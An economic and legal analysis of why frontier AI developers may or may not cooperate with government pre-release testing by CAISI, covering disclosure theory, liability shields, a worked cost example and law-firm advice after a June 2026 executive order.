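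In this model, a firm can't fix a problem until it has paid to look for it, and looking makes the regulator more likely to learn of anything the firm leaves unfixed. Suppose a problem does $3 million of harm, and the regulator catches 30% of firms that investigated and left it unfixed, but only 15% of firms that never investigated. With a $10 million fine, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $3 million if it leaves the problem unfixed. That equals the harm, so the firm has the right incentive to fix it. A firm that never looked expects to pay only $1.5 million, which gives firms a reason not to look.

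The obvious remedy is to double the fine for firms that didn't investigate. Regulators often can't tell who did, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on clues. One clue is how the regulator discovered the violation, since a firm that its own documents gave away has probably investigated. In their example, documents expose 70% of the investigating firms that the regulator catches, but only 20% of the others. If the regulator fines a firm one and a third times the harm when documents exposed it, and eight times the harm when they didn't, both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm they cause. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and a third.)

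Another of their proposals, "inverse negligence", would add a penalty when a firm causes harm that it would have prevented if it had investigated. American law tends to favor firms that don't investigate, since punitive damages depend partly on what a company knew. Courts could easily identify developers that skipped government testing, because CAISI knows which models it has tested. A legislature could therefore penalize developers for skipping it, without relying on indirect evidence that they avoided investigating.

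### What people infer from silence

Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, and everyone knows that CAISI has tested all of them. If none of them publishes its score, the public assumes that each has the average score, 5.5. Developers with a 6 or more therefore publish their scores. The public now assumes that the rest average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score is left, and it has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process "unraveling", and it implies that no law is needed to make companies disclose test results.

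Voluntary disclosure often fails to bring out bad news in practice, and why it fails is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. One reason is that people are too trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and the other participants were not suspicious enough of silence.

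Another reason is that a silent company may not have tested its product. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), this possibility lets companies with bad results hide among those with no results.

A law that forces companies to publish their test results would stop them from hiding bad ones, but it might also lead them not to test. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies a seller that can test its product for free. If the seller may keep the result private, buyers suspect that its silence conceals something bad, so the seller tests to dispel that suspicion. If every seller that tests must publish, silence means only that the seller didn't test, so it can avoid publishing a bad result by not testing.

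Polinsky and Shavell found a similar effect when testing costs money. Companies test more if they can keep bad results private, so the public may learn more good news when disclosure is voluntary and more bad news when it is compulsory. Either rule can be better overall. The choice doesn't matter if companies must compensate everyone their products hurt, whether or not they were careless, because buyers then have no reason to care about the risk.

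These models concern buyers, but a regulator can also discourage testing. In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022), a company can test a product for free while a regulator decides whether to leave it on the market. If the regulator sees every result and has much stricter safety standards than the company, the company may stop testing early, because mildly worrying evidence would lead the regulator to withdraw a product the company still considers safe. If the company could test in private, it would keep testing and withdraw the product itself if it found something serious, so both sides can gain from privacy. When their standards are similar, the regulator does better by seeing every result. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) reaches a related conclusion about fines for hiding results. Stricter enforcement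 leads companies to hide less but also test less, so the best policy may tolerate some hiding.

A leading AI developer can't stay as ignorant as the sellers in these economic models, because it has to know what its AI can do in order to improve and sell it. But it can still choose not to run an extra test for a danger no customer has asked about, or withhold the version without safeguards from CAISI. The problem Herresthal describes is most likely to arise in these choices, especially if the developer thinks officials are too cautious.

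A developer that stays silent about its test results could be hiding a bad score or just respecting the government's wishes, because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations and the NSA's benchmark is classified. The public knows that the leading developers have agreements with CAISI, so silence would look more suspicious if results were normally published.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the flaw has a 20% chance of causing harm if it stays in the model, and the harm would cost the developer $500 million. If the developer skips the test, it expects to lose 10% × 20% × $500 million, or $10 million.

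A government test would find 60% of such flaws. Each flaw it found would cost $20 million to fix, and the test would delay the launch at a cost of $8 million. On average, the developer would spend $1.2 million on fixes and lose $4 million to flaws the test missed. Including the delay, the total is $13.2 million, which is $3.2 million more than the developer would lose by not cooperating. Cooperating therefore pays only if its other benefits are worth more than $3.2 million.

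A law could provide that by shielding the developer from 80% of its liability for flaws that the test missed. The people harmed by such a flaw would bear the cost, because they would collect $100 million instead of $500 million.

The shield has to exclude flaws that the test found. Without a shield, a developer that leaves a known flaw in its model expects to lose 20% × $500 million, or $100 million, so it will spend $20 million to fix the flaw. If an 80% shield covers known flaws too, the expected loss falls to $20 million, the same as the cost of the fix. If the shield were slightly wider or the fix slightly more expensive, the developer would save money by leaving the flaw in place. The public would then face the same $10 million of expected harm as if nobody had tested the model.

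Something similar may have happened with American pollution laws. Guerrero and Innes used data from 1989 to 2003 to study state laws protecting firms that audited themselves. They found that limited protection tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it because firms had less reason to prevent violations.

The answer changes easily with the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one feature of the original example, with costs in millions of dollars.

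| Change to the example | Cost of skipping the test | Cost of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.2 | Skipping is cheaper by 3.2 |
| The test finds every flaw | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| The test causes no delay | 10 | 5.2 | Testing is cheaper by 4.8 |
| The model has a 20% chance of a flaw | 20 | 18.4 | Testing is cheaper by 1.6 |
| Harm costs $1 billion | 20 | 17.2 | Testing is cheaper by 2.8 |
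| Victims win half their cases without a test and three-quarters with one | 5 | 12.2 | Skipping is cheaper by 7.2 |
| A developer that skipped the test pays $660 million for harm | 13.2 | 13.2 | Equal |

Delay matters more than the quality of the test. Even a perfect test only lets the developer break even, while a test that fits into the developer's existing schedule covers its cost even without a shield. Officials could therefore persuade more developers to take part by working faster. In this example, they would need to cut the cost of the delay from $8 million to $4.8 million.

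The row on victims' lawsuits adds Pfaff and Sanchirico's concern. If the test's records help victims win, cooperating becomes much less attractive. No shield for missed flaws could make up the difference, because even a complete one would save the developer only $3 million. However, a reassuring report from CAISI might also help the developer's defence.

The final row replaces the shield with a penalty for skipping the test. The penalty gives the developer the same incentive as the 80% shield, but victims still receive full compensation.

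A shield may not benefit the public. In the original example, the test prevents $6 million of expected harm and costs $9.2 million in fixes and delay. If those costs are losses to society as well as to the developer, the test isn't worth doing, and the shield only moves the loss to victims. But a delay may mostly shift sales to a competitor, leaving customers about as well off. If the cost of delay is left out, the test is worth $4.8 million to society. The public might also value what officials learn about AI from the test.

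The example also overstates the value of the government's test, because developers test their own models first. Suppose the developer's staff have already found 60% of the flaws, and CAISI would find half of the rest. CAISI's work would then save the developer $1.6 million, before counting the cost of any delay. If a 30-day review costs $8 million, those savings would cover six days of review.

### What lawyers told developers in June 2026

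Several law firms advised developers on this decision when President Trump signed his order in June 2026. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* recommended an internal working group to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of taking part before officials finished the framework.

The lawyers worried most about what a developer would hand over. Ropes & Gray warned that giving the government a model before release could put intellectual property at risk, and that the choice of trusted partners could give some companies an advantage. Foreign developers might get into trouble at home for submitting a model to an American intelligence agency. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* listed points to negotiate, including trade secrets, who would receive the model, and whether to hand over its weights.

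Ropes & Gray also pointed out that opponents might subpoena information about software flaws that a developer had shared through the government's clearinghouse. Arnold & Porter thought it unclear what protection participants would have from liability, FOIA requests or loss of privilege if the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats expired.

Staying out also carried risks. Ropes & Gray predicted that a company that refused voluntary terms might face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, and that the terms could become a standard of care if enough companies accepted them. In court, that standard would work somewhat like the penalty in the last row of the table.

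None of the four firms told developers that joining the review would protect them from prosecutors or lawsuits. Ropes & Gray mentioned possible protection under the 2015 law, but only for qualifying information about cybersecurity. WilmerHale reassured clients that the order gave the government no veto over a launch, but ten days later the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Why nearly all of them take part

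Despite these risks, no leading American developer appears to have refused CAISI outright, though Meta was slow to join. The best-known gaps in cooperation, over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1, involve Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI's colleagues in the Commerce Department can take a model off the American market, a power the British institute lacks.

Government pressure explains the later agreements better than the first ones. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, when no American agency had yet used export law to restrict access to a model. They had more to gain from expert help, a reputation for responsibility and some influence over future rules. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, two months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Since June, every developer has known that officials can shut down a model within a day. The developer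 in the worked example should cooperate if a similar shutdown would cost it $100 million and refusing would make one at least 3.2 percentage points more likely.

Federal purchasing also gives the government leverage. WilmerHale expected the order's voluntary terms to become part of procurement standards. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. If a developer made a 10% profit on a contract that size, a 16-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning would be worth the missing $3.2 million. But the order doesn't make testing a condition of selling to the government, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over contract terms after years of taking part in testing. Developers may think testing keeps them eligible for contracts but doesn't help them win any.

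Taking part may also help developers avoid stricter laws, because a voluntary system that appears to work is an argument against a compulsory one. It gives them a say in the rules too. For example, some commented on the draft framework. According to Arnold & Porter, the administration withdrew an earlier version of the June order on May 21, after the president reportedly worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors, and later softened the order.

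In a large industry, each company would be tempted to leave cooperation with government testing to the others, since all of them benefit if Congress holds off on regulation. But there are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so one refusal is conspicuous and could ruin every developer's argument for holding off. Not all developers want the lightest possible rules, though. Anthropic, for example, opposed SB 3444 in Illinois.

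The practical benefits are easier to see. Help like CAISI's with ChatGPT Agent costs a developer little if the testing runs alongside its own.

After the suspension of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic and OpenAI both worked more closely with officials. If developers had joined mainly because they expected leniency, some of them should have pulled back. Developers may still hope that officials will go easier on them for cooperating, but a developer that expected no leniency and only feared the consequences of refusing would also have worked more closely with officials.
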